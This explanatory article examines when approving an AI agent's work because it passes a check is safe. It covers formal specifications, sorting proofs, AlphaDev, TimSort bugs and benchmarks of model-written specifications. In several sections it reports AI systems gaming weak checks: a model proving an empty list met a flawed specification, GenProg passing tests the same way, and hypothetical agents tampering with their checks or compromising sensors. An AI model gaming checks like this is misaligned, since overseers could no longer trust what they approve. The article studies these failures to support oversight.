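# When Checking Results Is Enough to Approve an AI's Work, and When It Is Not

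## What does it mean to approve an AI's work on its results?

Outcome-based endorsement means approving the work of an artificial intelligence (AI) system because its result passes a check, however it was produced. For example, a programmer might ask an AI system for code, run it on some test cases, see the right answers and use it without reading it. She could instead read the code, follow what each part does, and approve it because she understands why it works. Most approvals mix the two. But people increasingly lack the time to read code. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026) observe in *Djinnlang* that language models (AI systems that generate text and code) now write large amounts of code with little or no human supervision.

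The overseer is the person or system that decides whether the work passes. It may be an employee who reviews a report, or a program that compares answers with an answer key. The agent is the AI system whose work the overseer judges. Researchers have not settled on a definition of "AI agent". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of evaluation methods, builds on a proposal with five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for an AI that makes plans, adapts during multi-step tasks, and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or delegating to other agents. Here the term also covers simpler systems, such as a language model that writes one short function, because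 questions about approval arise for them too.

An agent's work can take the form of an artifact, a finished product such as a program or a proof that the overseer can examine before anyone uses it. It can also consist of open-world actions, which are steps taken where nobody can list in advance everything they might affect. Examples include changing the configuration of a live company system and sending an email to a customer. A task sometimes includes both, as when an agent writes a program, which is an artifact, and then runs it on the company's servers, which is an action.

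### A list to sort and a bill to cut

Suppose an overseer asks an agent for a routine that sorts a list of whole numbers into increasing order. Given 3, 1, 3, 2, the routine should return 1, 2, 3, 3. Henniger and colleagues call sorting the canonical example for any specification language. It is a good example because a few lines can state what the routine must achieve without saying how.

Such a statement is a formal specification if it is precise enough for a machine to check. It has a precondition, which says which inputs the program may receive, and a postcondition, which says which results are acceptable for a given input. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, credit the idea to the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who proposed it in 1969, and write it as a triple:

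$$\{P\}\; F(x)\; \{Q\}$$

A specification requires that if the input $x$ satisfies the precondition $P$, then the output of the program $F$ must satisfy the postcondition $Q$. Prasetya and colleagues point out that a specification can be written without this notation, as a short function in an ordinary programming language such as Python, provided a computer can run it and get a yes or a no.

For the sorting routine, $P$ says only that the input $l$ is a list of whole numbers. $Q$ relates $l$ to the output $r$ and has two clauses:

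- every number occurs exactly as often in $r$ as in $l$, that is, $\mathrm{count}(e,l)=\mathrm{count}(e,r)$ for every $e$;
- no number in $r$ is greater than the one after it, that is, $r_i \le r_{i+1}$ for every position $i$ except the last.

The clause about counting makes $r$ a permutation of $l$, meaning that it contains the same numbers, possibly in another order. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) states the correctness of a sorting function in essentially this way for Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and treats any function that meets both demands as a sorting algorithm.

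Nothing in the specification favours one method. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and slots each into its place among those already in order. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half and then interleaves them. Both satisfy $Q$, and for any given list they must return the same answer, because only one arrangement of whole numbers meets both clauses. Henniger and colleagues turned this kind of uniqueness into a rule. In Djinnlang, the language they designed, a person writes only a specification $q$, and the toolchain normally rejects it unless

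$$pre(x) \land q(x,o_1) \land q(x,o_2) \implies o_1 = o_2$$

The specification must allow at most one output for each permitted input. A language model writes the code, a proof that the specification meets this condition, and a proof that the code meets the specification. A separate program, the verifier, checks the proofs. Henniger and colleagues conclude that people almost never need to read the generated code. This comes close to pure outcome-based endorsement, because the person relying on the program knows what it computes without knowing how.

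The next case, which is invented, is at the other end of the range. A company rents its computing from a cloud provider and pays for servers by the hour and storage by the gigabyte. The bill is $100,000 a month. The head of infrastructure tells an agent to cut it by 20 percent and gives it administrator access to the account. The agent can see what each server costs. It can swap large machines for smaller ones, switch machines off, delete stored data or move it to slower and cheaper storage, and commit the company to a year of use in return for a discount. It works for several days and reports that it has finished. The next monthly bill is $79,000.

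The overseer has an exact check here as well. "The new bill is at most 0.8 times the old one" is even easier for a machine to evaluate than the sorting postcondition. But the sorting postcondition is very nearly everything a user wants from a sorting routine, while the bill is a proxy, a measure that stands in for what the overseer cares about. That is presumably a company that does everything it did before and pays less for it. Nobody has written down what "everything it did before" includes. The agent also changes a running system, and other people rely on parts of it that the overseer may never have heard of. How far a passed check justifies approval therefore depends on whether the specification is complete, whether the check settles every case of use, whether everything that matters has already happened, and whether the work could have altered the check.

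### Process and outcome

The overseer could also judge either task by its method. For the sorting routine, that means reading the code and understanding, for example, why merging two sorted halves gives a sorted whole. For the cloud bill, it means reading the agent's plan before it acts and asking why each step saves money and who uses the machine it affects. This takes longer and requires more knowledge than reading a number off an invoice.

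People nonetheless approve a lot of work on this basis, often because they have no results to look at. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun collected examples in an April 2022 post for Ought, where they were building the AI research assistant Elicit. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because its deployment plan and modules were well understood. Archaeologists trust a date for early stone tools because they can reason about the age of the surrounding sediment. Nobody could have gained confidence in either case by watching many similar attempts succeed.

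Stuhlmüller and Byun place machine learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. At the process-based end, people break a task into steps that a human can understand, and they supervise the reasoning in each step directly. At the outcome-based end, developers optimise the whole system on a signal about its final results. Their outcome-based example is MuZero, which reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data or built-in knowledge of the rules. One component of MuZero looks like a model of how the game unfolds, but training adjusts all the components together to win, so that component need not represent the game in a way a person could interpret.

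They expected most systems to fall somewhere in between, and their sketch of an AI adviser on business decisions shows how. Developers could train the adviser on business returns, so that it learns to recommend whatever looks good in hindsight. They could instead train it to imitate decisions that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, judged to be good in advance. Or they could train it by imitation and add a black-box predictor of long-term results, which chooses only among options that the supervisor would find about equally sensible. An agent for cutting cloud bills could be trained in the same three ways.

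Stuhlmüller and Byun preferred the process-based end for two reasons. One is that some tasks, such as forecasting the next thirty years or advising on policy, have outcomes that nobody can collect in time, or at all. Developers who can train only on outcomes will get systems that are good at holding people's attention or predicting the next half hour, and poor at the long-range questions where help would be most useful. A supervisor can still judge whether the reasoning behind a thirty-year forecast is sound.

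Stuhlmüller and Byun's other reason is that systems can game outcome measures. No one knows how to specify an objective such as avoiding side effects that people would dislike if they understood them, so developers use proxies. More capable systems are better at raising the proxy by the easiest means, which Stuhlmüller and Byun thought would eventually include compromising sensors and corrupting institutions. A supervisor who never looks at outcome measures leaves none to game, but the supervisor's opinion of a step is also a measure, and a system can learn to produce steps that merely look reasonable. People still disagree about what an overseer must understand of an agent's reasoning for this kind of supervision to be safe.

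The post states a position from 2022, and its picture of the field has aged. Its authors wrote that process-based systems were ahead at the time because most software used little machine learning, and used it for small, fairly interpretable steps. They also expected strong pressure towards outcome-based systems, because optimising a whole system for one measure nearly always improves it on that measure. By 2026 that pressure was visible in how developers train models to reason. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares the two kinds of feedback in small language models, describes most reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks as relying on outcomes alone.

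The spectrum describes how developers build and train a system, but an overseer can approve the system's work on a different basis. The verifier in Djinnlang accepts or rejects a program the same way whether the model that wrote it learned from outcomes or from step-by-step supervision. Approval and training are connected when approval is used during training, because it then changes the agent itself.

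### Approval during training

In reinforcement learning, an AI system makes many attempts at a task, and a person or a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

A high score in training is therefore a form of approval, and it affects more of the agent's work than approval in use does. An overseer who wrongly accepts a finished piece of work has one bad piece of work to deal with, but wrongly rewarding an attempt in training makes the agent more likely to do the same kind of thing again, on tasks the overseer will never see. Suppose the cloud agent had trained on thousands of simulated company accounts, with the percentage fall in the bill as its reward. Any two ways of saving 20 percent would have earned the same score, and training would have strengthened both, even if the head of infrastructure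 would have objected to one of them.

In mathematics problems, a program can check the final answer while people separately mark the steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) did this in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Supervising only outcomes produced about as few wrong final answers as supervising the steps, and it needed less labelling. But they found that correct reasoning required either supervising the steps or using a learned scoring model that emulated that supervision. In the best earlier results, 14.0 percent of the solutions with a correct final answer contained a reasoning error. Uesato and colleagues reduced this to 3.4 percent, while the share of wrong final answers fell only from 16.8 to 12.7 percent. An overseer who checked only final answers would have missed most of the improvement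 in reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues found in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) that flaws of this sort also harm the training of scoring models. They trained several such models on otherwise identical data and had each pick the best of 500 candidate solutions to a problem. The models trained on marks for individual steps chose better than those trained on whole-solution verdicts, however much training data they used. Among the models trained on verdicts, those whose verdicts came from a simple check of the final answer did worst. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which the check counts as good examples. They also cautioned that their problem set, MATH, arguably exaggerates this weakness, so the gap may be narrower in other fields.

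Grading an AI's steps has drawbacks too. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, feedback on the process can make training less stable and lead models to write overlong chains of reasoning, whereas rewarding outcomes alone lets them learn shortcuts such as memorised patterns and surface cues. Some researchers therefore combine the two kinds of reward. David Lindner, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2025), discussed a method called MONA in which the agent receives two rewards at each step: one for how well it did at the task, and one for how sensible humans judge the action to be in the long term. He said the task reward is often zero for an intermediate plan because the plan has not achieved anything yet. If a cloud agent trained this way proposed moving old files to cheaper storage, its score would depend mostly on someone's opinion of the proposal, given before the next bill arrived.

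## When is checking the result enough?

Checking the result is enough when the overseer would accept any work that passes the check. The sorting routine nearly meets this condition. Its specification $Q$ requires only that the output be in order and be a rearrangement of the input.

Suppose a careful engineer submits a merge sort, and someone with a grudge against the company submits four thousand lines of code that nobody can follow. If both routines meet $Q$ on every list, they always give the same answer, because $Q$ allows only one answer for each list. A user who needs only the sorted list loses nothing by using the second routine.

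The general claim has the same form. Let $A$ be the set of all input-output pairs that the overseer would accept, $S$ the set of pairs that the specification accepts, and $U$ the set of inputs that the program $F$ will receive in use. Then

$$\text{if } S\subseteq A \text{ and } (x,F(x))\in S \text{ for every } x\in U,\ \text{then } (x,F(x))\in A \text{ for every } x\in U.$$

The proof takes one step, since every pair the program produces lies in $S$ and everything in $S$ lies in $A$. None of the premises depends on who wrote $F$, so the conclusion holds even if the author was careless, hostile, or an AI system whose workings nobody understands. An overseer who approves code based on reading it lacks this protection, because she can misread the code and a hostile author can write it to mislead her.

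A specification with $S\subseteq A$ is complete in the sense that it leaves out nothing that matters. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) calls this property soundness and uses "completeness" for the converse, $A\subseteq S$, which means that the specification accepts everything the overseer would accept. In the paper's example, a program must find the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. If the number is 20 and the list is 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, a specification that accepts any position holding a 20 would let a wrong answer through. The paper calls this specification unsound, while in the sense used here it is incomplete. A specification that doesn't allow the answer "not found" has the opposite fault of rejecting correct programs, which wastes good work but lets no bad work through.

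An overly strict precondition is more dangerous than an overly strict postcondition. If the precondition wrongly requires each number to be greater than the one before, the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 doesn't satisfy it, so a program can pass verification and still do anything with that list.

### The four conditions

Approval on results is safe if four conditions hold:

- Coverage: the specification is complete. This rules out work that passes while damaging something nobody wrote down.
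- Reach: the check settles the specification for every case of use. This rules out work that is right on the cases somebody tried and wrong on another.
- Timing: everything that matters has happened by the time of the check. This rules out work whose harm arrives later.
- Independence: the work cannot alter the check. This rules out work that passes by changing the test, its data or the person who reads the verdict.

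The argument has two premises, coverage and reach. Timing matters because the argument treats the work as a finished pair of input and output. Independence matters because the argument assumes that any pair that passes the check is in $S$.

A sorting routine meets the timing condition almost automatically, because it does nothing more after returning the list. The independence condition requires ordinary precautions. A hostile routine that can write to the input list could overwrite both the input and the output with 1, 2, 3, 4, and a checker that compared the two would find nothing wrong, so the checker has to keep its own copy of the input. The routine could also send the list to a stranger while sorting it, and an overseer concerned about that can run it on a machine with no network connection. The coverage condition is nearly met, with exceptions such as how long the routine takes.

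Reach is harder to meet because nobody can test the program on every list. An overseer can meet this condition by checking each output as the program produces it, checking every case that could make a difference, or proving the result for all inputs.

### Checking each output

The overseer does not need to know that a routine sorts every list if she can tell whether it has sorted this one. To test for order, she compares each number in the output with the next. For the input 3, 1, 3, 2 and the output 1, 2, 3, 3, that takes three comparisons. To test that the output is a rearrangement of the input, she counts how often each number occurs in the input, then subtracts one for each occurrence in the output. All the counts should end at zero. She needs both tests because the output 1, 2, 3 is in order but is missing a 3, and a routine that always returned an empty list would pass the test for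 order every time.

This check takes much less computation than the work it checks. Any routine that sorts a million different numbers by comparing them needs about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, while the test for order needs 999,999 and the counting needs one pass through each list. If a test fails, the surrounding program can discard the answer and call a slower, trusted routine. The user therefore never receives a wrongly sorted list, even if the fast routine is wrong half the time.

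For many problems a checker needs help. A certifying algorithm returns its answer together with a certificate, which is extra data that lets a simple program confirm the answer. The greatest common divisor is a small example. Suppose a program claims that the largest whole number dividing both 252 and 198 is 18. The checker can confirm by division that 18 divides both, but a larger divisor might exist. If the program also returns the numbers 4 and −5, the checker computes

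$$4\times 252-5\times 198=18.$$

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must divide the left-hand side, so it must divide 18 and cannot be larger than 18. The checker has confirmed the answer with a little arithmetic, without looking at how the program found the numbers. A sorting routine can be certifying too. It returns each number with its position in the input, and the checker confirms that every position occurs exactly once and that the input has that number there.

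Specifications written for proofs can serve as checks of this kind. Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust, ordinarily treats a specification as a logical statement and does not run it. Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus so that a specification compiles into a function that takes an input and an output and returns yes or no. They did this to test whether the specifications were right, but an overseer could run such a function on every answer a program gives.

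Checking outputs reveals an error only when somebody is already waiting for the answer, and it doesn't help when the program crashes or never finishes. Some claims also can't be checked quickly. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) reports a 17-instruction program that sorts any three numbers, which thirteen runs are enough to confirm. The researchers also showed that no shorter program does so, but this required searching a space of roughly $10^{32}$ programs, which took more than three days.

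### Checking every case

Thirteen test runs are enough to check many routines that sort three 64-bit numbers, even though the numbers can take $2^{192}$ combinations of values, about $6\times 10^{57}$. These routines only compare numbers and move them, so what they do depends only on the order of the numbers and on which of them tie. Such a routine makes the same moves on 5, 9, 5 as on 1, 2, 1, because every comparison comes out the same. Three numbers have thirteen possible patterns of order and ties, so one test for each pattern covers every possible input.

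Three numbers have 13 such patterns. If all three differ there are 6 orders. If exactly two tie, any of the three can be the odd one out, and it can be smaller or larger than the pair, which gives 6 more. The last pattern is three equal numbers. For $N$ numbers, the count is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \left\{{N \atop k}\right\} k!$$

where the term in braces is the number of ways to divide $N$ positions into $k$ groups of ties and $k!$ is the number of ways to put those groups in order. Five numbers have 541 patterns.

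Sorting networks need even fewer tests. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which compares the values in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. By the zero-one principle, if a network sorts every sequence of zeros and ones, it sorts every sequence of numbers. A network with five inputs therefore needs $2^5 = 32$ tests.

| Numbers to sort | Patterns of order and ties | Sequences of zeros and ones |
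|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 8 |
| 5 | 541 | 32 |
| 6 | 4,683 | 64 |
| 8 | 545,835 | 256 |

To prove this, suppose a network fails on some sequence by putting a larger number $b$ before a smaller number $a$. If we replace every number that is at least $b$ with 1 and every other number with 0, the replacement never reverses the order of two values. A comparator puts the smaller of two values first, so each comparator leaves the new values arranged as it left the old ones. The network must then put the 1 that replaced $b$ before the 0 that replaced $a$, so it also fails on a sequence of zeros and ones. A test on all such sequences would find the fault.

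The principle applies to comparators, but it fails for some programs that look much like sorting networks. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) give a program of 26 processor instructions that sorts every sequence of four zeros and ones but does not sort 4, 3, 2, 1. It fails because it uses conditional moves, instructions that copy a value only if the latest comparison had a certain result. When numbers are replaced by zeros and ones, two different numbers can both become 0. Comparing them then yields "equal" instead of "less", and the program copies something else. Mankowitz and colleagues proved that the principle holds if each conditional move touches only values that lie between the two numbers last compared. Whenever the replacement makes those two numbers equal, it makes everything between them equal too, so it doesn't matter whether the copy happens.

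An overseer who checks every case still needs to know something about the program. A hostile author could write a routine that sorts correctly unless the first number is 8,675,309, and all 13 tests would miss it. Passing the tests proves a program correct only if the program cannot contain such a special case. A simple scanner can confirm this by checking that the code contains only moves, comparisons and conditional moves, without anyone having to understand why those instructions, in that order, produce a sorted list.

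### AlphaDev

Mankowitz and colleagues at DeepMind used this kind of check to train an AI system called AlphaDev. It learned by reinforcement learning to play a game in which each move adds one processor instruction to a program. The reward combined correctness and speed. To score correctness, the training software ran the program on the test sequences and compared its outputs with the correct ones. AlphaDev started from scratch, with no human-written routine to improve on.

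It found a routine for three numbers with 17 instructions, against 18 in the best human version, and one for five numbers with 42 against 46. For four numbers it matched the human record of 28. It is easy to explain afterwards why one of the removed instructions was unnecessary, though the check did not depend on anyone noticing the reason. At one point the three-number routine must find the smallest of $A$, $B$ and $C$, and the human version compared all three. But an earlier step has already ensured that $B \le C$, so the smaller of $A$ and $B$ is the answer, and one instruction can be removed.

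Training on final answers to mathematics problems rewarded some solutions with faulty reasoning, because a wrong method sometimes gives the right number. AlphaDev's reward avoided this problem for sorting short sequences of fixed length, because a method that correctly sorts every pattern of order and ties is correct for all such sequences.

People still reviewed the routines before using them. The researchers translated those for three, four and five numbers into C++ and submitted them to LLVM, the open-source compiler project whose standard library many C++ programs use. The library adopted them, the first change to that part of its code in over a decade. According to Mankowitz and colleagues, sorting became up to 70 percent faster for sequences of five numbers and about 1.7 percent faster for sequences of more than 250,000, and programs call these routines trillions of times a day. LLVM's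 source code still has separate sorting routines for three, four and five numbers. One of its helper functions assumes that two of its three inputs are already in order, which matches the saving described above.

The evidence that AlphaDev's routines are fast is weaker than the evidence that they are correct. The researchers often rewarded short programs instead of fast ones because length is easier to measure. For routines that sort three numbers, length and running time were almost perfectly correlated (1.00). For branching programs that sort up to five numbers, the correlation was −0.68, so the researchers measured the running time of such programs directly. Even for three numbers, the shortest program was not always the fastest. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) presents a plain C++ routine that two recent compilers turn into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. In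 single benchmark runs, after subtracting the benchmark's overhead, AlphaDev's routine took about 6 percent longer than this one with one compiler and about 24 percent longer with another. Thirteen tests can establish that a routine sorts three numbers correctly on any machine, but a benchmark measures its speed only on the machines and compilers tested.

### Why random tests are weaker

AlphaDev also produced a program for decoding whole numbers stored in a compact format called VarInt. Its correctness reward for this task was based on 80 inputs that covered common uses. The decoder takes up to five bytes, which can have about $10^{12}$ values, so the tests could not show how the program would behave on the other inputs.

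More tests help less than one might expect. Suppose a program takes one 64-bit number and goes wrong on exactly one of the $2^{64}$ possible values. The probability that a million random tests include that value is

$$1-\left(1-2^{-64}\right)^{10^6}\approx\frac{10^6}{2^{64}}\approx 5\times10^{-14},$$

or about 5 in $10^{14}$. For an even chance of finding the fault, a computer that ran a billion tests per second would need about 400 years. An honest programmer might never make so narrow a mistake, but a hostile one can easily write one in, and can also choose the value that will do the most damage.

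Random tests can also miss broad faults. Seven of the 13 patterns for three numbers involve a tie, and two random 64-bit numbers almost never tie. A million random triples would very probably leave those seven patterns untested, so the 13 chosen tests would check more than the million random ones.

Random tests support a claim about how often a program fails. If a million inputs drawn at random from the program's actual use all give correct answers, the overseer can be about 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than 3 in a million such inputs. That may be enough for a program that recommends films, but it is of little use when somebody can choose inputs to cause trouble. This happens on Codeforces, a programming contest site, where competitors construct "hacks", inputs meant to break other people's solutions that have already passed the official tests. Agarwal and colleagues took some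 of their test cases from these hacks.

### Proving it for all inputs

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs because it follows the steps of the program and leaves the numbers unspecified. For example, a proof that insertion sort works uses an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the run. The invariant is that after $k$ steps, the first $k$ numbers are in order and the whole list is a rearrangement of the input. This is true at the start, when $k$ is 0. If it is true after $k$ steps, inserting the next number in its place makes it true after $k+1$. When $k$ reaches the length of the list, the whole list is in order and is a rearrangement of the input, which is the sorting specification.

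A person who reads this proof learns why insertion sort works, but the overseer does not have to read it. She can give the program, the specification and the proof to a proof checker, which checks that each step follows from the ones before. It does not matter who wrote the proof, because a correct checker rejects false proofs even from a hostile author. The overseer must still trust the checker, the compiler and the machine, together called the trusted base.

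TimSort shows how much a proof can add to testing and long use. It is the default sorting method in Java, Python and Android, and de Gouw and de Boer estimate that billions of devices use it. After proving two simpler sorting routines correct with KeY, a tool for verifying Java programs, they and their colleagues tried to prove Java's version of TimSort correct. They could not complete the proof, and *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (de Gouw, Rot and colleagues, 2015) traces the failure to an error in the code.

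TimSort divides an array into runs, which are stretches already in order, and then merges them. It keeps the lengths of the unmerged runs in a table whose size it fixes in advance. The programmers calculated that size from a rule that each run must be longer than the next one and longer than the next two combined. Under this rule, run lengths increase so quickly from newest to oldest that 40 slots are enough for any array Java allows. The code tried to restore the rule each time it added a run, but it checked only the three newest lengths.

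*Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) shows the failure with the run lengths 120, 80, 25, 20, 30. Because 25 is less than 20 + 30, the code merges the runs of 25 and 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45, 30. The code then stops merging, because 80 exceeds 45 + 30 and 45 exceeds 30. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, which breaks the rule. Enough violations of this kind produce more runs than the table can hold. De Gouw and colleagues constructed an array of 67,108,864 elements that needs 41 slots where Java had allocated 40, and the sort stopped with an error. Random arrays would be very unlikely to reveal the fault, because they seldom contain long runs and TimSort pads the short ones to nearly equal lengths.

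Java's maintainers had already received a bug report about the same symptom. They raised the table size for mid-sized arrays from 19 to 24 and marked the problem as fixed. The attempt at a proof led to the cause because the invariant is a claim about every input, so a single counterexample prevents the proof even if no user has ever seen a failure. Checking outputs would not have helped, because the routine crashed instead of returning a badly sorted list.

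Python and Android fixed TimSort by repairing its merging rule, while Java's maintainers only enlarged the table again. De Gouw and colleagues produced machine-checked proofs for Android's repair and for their own, which checks the four newest lengths. They objected that nobody fully understood why Java's fix worked and that no machine-checked proof supported it. Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018), in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, later reported a bug in the Java version that can make sorting fail partway through.

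Even the successful proofs established only the properties in their specification. De Gouw and colleagues proved that the repaired routine always finishes without crashing, but not that its output is sorted or that it is a rearrangement of the input. The postcondition for the whole routine is "true", which a routine that left every array unchanged would also satisfy.

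## What can a formal specification leave out?

A weak specification is hard to recognise when it contains part of the right definition. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms, describes an example involving GenProg. This system repairs faulty software by making many altered copies, keeping those that do best on a set of tests and altering them again. Given a sorting program with a bug and tests that checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order, GenProg produced a program that passed by always returning an empty list.

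The sorting specification $Q$ rules the program out with its clause about counting. But people who write formal specifications still make GenProg's testers' mistake. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, had language models write programs, together with proofs that the programs met given specifications. One specification was meant to describe sorting a list and dropping duplicates, so that 5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123 would become 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123. It required the result $r$ to be in order and to satisfy, for the input $l$ and every number $x$,

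$$x\in r \iff \big(x\in l \ \land\ \mathrm{count}(x,r)=1\big).$$

A model returned the empty list for every input and proved that this met the specification. If $r$ is empty, no $x$ is in it and no $x$ occurs in it once, so both sides of the equivalence are false and it holds. The specification accepts any selection from the input that is in order and has no repeats. In the example, it accepts 64 outputs, only one of which is right. Moving the requirement about counting outside the equivalence would fix the specification.

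*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a similar case that human reviewers missed. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both lists and none to occur twice. Experts labelled it "strong", although an empty list always satisfies it. It did not require every shared element to appear in the result. Changing a one-way implication to a two-way one added that requirement.

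### What "in order and a rearrangement" omits

Two 3s in a list of whole numbers are interchangeable, which is why $Q$ allows only one output. But most lists that people sort contain records, such as customer orders with a name, a date and an amount. Suppose a company lists its orders alphabetically by customer and then sorts them by date. The staff may expect the orders for any one day to stay alphabetical. A sort that keeps tied records in their original order is called stable. Merge sort is normally stable, but heapsort and the usual versions of quicksort are not. If ten orders share a date, a specification that requires only that the output be a rearrangement of the input in date order accepts all $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ arrangements of those ten.

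Djinnlang's rule against specifications that permit more than one output would expose this gap. A third clause closes it by requiring tied records to keep their input order.

The GNU C Library (glibc), which supplies basic routines to most Linux systems, shows what can happen when nobody writes that clause down. For many years its sorting function, `qsort`, used merge sort whenever it could get enough memory, so its results were usually stable, though neither the C standard nor the documentation promised this. In October 2023, while developing version 2.39, the maintainers replaced merge sort with a variant of quicksort. The new routine also met the written specification, but programs had come to rely on the order of tied records. The maintainers restored merge sort in January 2024, noting also that the replacement was no faster. They did so about two weeks before releasing version 2.39,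 so no numbered release contained the unstable version. `qsort` still switches to heapsort when it cannot get the memory for merging, and tied records may then change places.

$Q$ does not limit memory use. Merge sort usually needs working space proportional to the length of the list, and heapsort needs almost none, but both satisfy $Q$. $Q$ does not limit running time either. Quicksort picks one element, divides the others into smaller and larger ones, and repeats this on each part. If every division splits off only one element, sorting a million numbers takes about $5\times10^{11}$ comparisons, against roughly 20 million for merge sort. At a billion comparisons a second, that is more than eight minutes instead of a fiftieth of a second. Someone who knows how the routine picks its elements can construct a list that causes this and use it to tie up a server.

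Running time can also reveal the data. Insertion sort needs only $n-1$ comparisons for a list of $n$ different numbers that is already in order and $n(n-1)/2$ for one in reverse order. If the numbers are secret, an outsider with a stopwatch learns something about them. A sorting network avoids this, provided each comparator takes a fixed time, because it makes the same comparisons whatever the values are. The requirement that time reveal nothing has a different form from $Q$:

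$$|x|=|y| \implies \mathrm{time}(F,x)=\mathrm{time}(F,y).$$

A formal specification of a sorting program can leave out the requirement that the program take the same time on any two inputs of the same length. This requirement compares two runs of the program. An ordinary postcondition relates one input to one output, so no postcondition on the sorted list can express it.

A general sorting routine also depends on a comparison function that its user supplies. C programmers often compare two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ by computing $a-b$ and checking the sign. With 32-bit numbers, 2,000,000,000 minus −2,000,000,000 is too large to store and typically wraps round to −294,967,296. The function then puts 2 billion below −2 billion. It also puts −2 billion below 0 and 0 below 2 billion, so no arrangement of these three numbers agrees with the function on every pair.

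A program can meet its specification and still be dangerous if a precondition excludes inputs that occur in practice. The C standard leaves the behaviour of the sorting function `qsort` undefined if comparisons are inconsistent, so glibc's version met its specification even while corrupting memory. In January 2024 the security company Qualys reported that this version could read and write memory outside the list when it received an inconsistent comparison function and ran short of memory. The fallback routine moved an element towards the start of the list until it met a smaller one, and relied on consistent comparisons to stop it in time. Qualys traced the fault back to 1992, but the glibc developers had already fixed it independently while rewriting the function.

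### "And nothing else changes"

A sorting routine that works directly on an array in memory could sort it correctly and also set a customer's balance to zero. $Q$ relates the array before to the array after, and the balance is in neither. Verification researchers handle this with a frame condition, which requires everything outside a stated set of locations to keep its value. If $s$ is the state of memory before the routine runs, $s'$ the state afterwards, and $M$ the set of locations it may change, the condition is

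$$s'(m)=s(m)\quad\text{for every location } m\notin M.$$

For the sorting routine, $M$ contains only the array. The condition takes one line because it protects every other location without naming any of them, including locations the specification's author doesn't know about. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, makes this convenient. The programmer lists the objects that a method may modify, and the verifier rejects the method if it might write to any other existing object.

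A frame condition can protect only what the verifier's model of the state includes. For a sorting routine, that is normally the program's memory, while files on disk, messages on a network and the temperature of the processor are usually outside it. The frame condition also restricts writing but not reading, so a routine could copy a password into the array it is allowed to change, if the postcondition let it. Here the postcondition prevents that by requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input. Lahiri lists side effects and programs that run several tasks at once among the open problems for specifications of real software, and asks what a postcondition would mean for code that responds to events as they arrive. Extending the model to cover a company's live systems takes far more work than listing the arrays a method may change.

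### How often specifications miss the intent

Language models now write specifications as well as programs, and several research groups have measured how well. Agarwal and colleagues built Verus-SpecGym for this purpose. It contains 581 problems from Codeforces, each described in ordinary language. An AI agent has to write a precondition and a postcondition, and the test software runs them on four kinds of case:

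- valid inputs, which the precondition should accept (80 per problem on average);
- invalid inputs, which it should reject (21);
- valid inputs with a correct answer, which the postcondition should accept (78);
- valid inputs with a wrong answer, which it should reject (55).

The agents had 75 minutes and $2.50 for each problem. They could test their drafts on three sample cases, none of which included an invalid input or a wrong answer. A specification passed only if it gave the right verdict on every case. The second column of figures shows how the agents would have scored without the invalid inputs and wrong answers.

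| Model | Passed every case | Passed the valid inputs and correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The gap between the columns is widest for GPT-5.3 Codex. Nearly a fifth of its specifications accepted everything they should have, but also something they shouldn't have. Some of these accepted invalid inputs, which mainly makes the proof harder. Others accepted wrong answers, such as pairs of numbers with a common divisor where the problem asked for pairs without one. A verifier would certify a program that gave those answers.

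Not every failure in the table is dangerous. Many specifications by the three lower-scoring models did not compile, so nobody could have used them to approve a program. Passing a finite set of cases does not guarantee that a specification is correct. Agarwal and colleagues also report that the difficulty was often in writing the specification rather than in solving the problem. They looked at 187 problems that have a single right answer for each input and for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a faulty specification. The model had written a correct Python program for 153 of them.

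An AI review of the specifications would have caught some of the faults. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 (26 percent) of the 191 that compiled but failed a test. A different model might have done better, since a model that misreads a problem when writing the specification may misread it again when judging.

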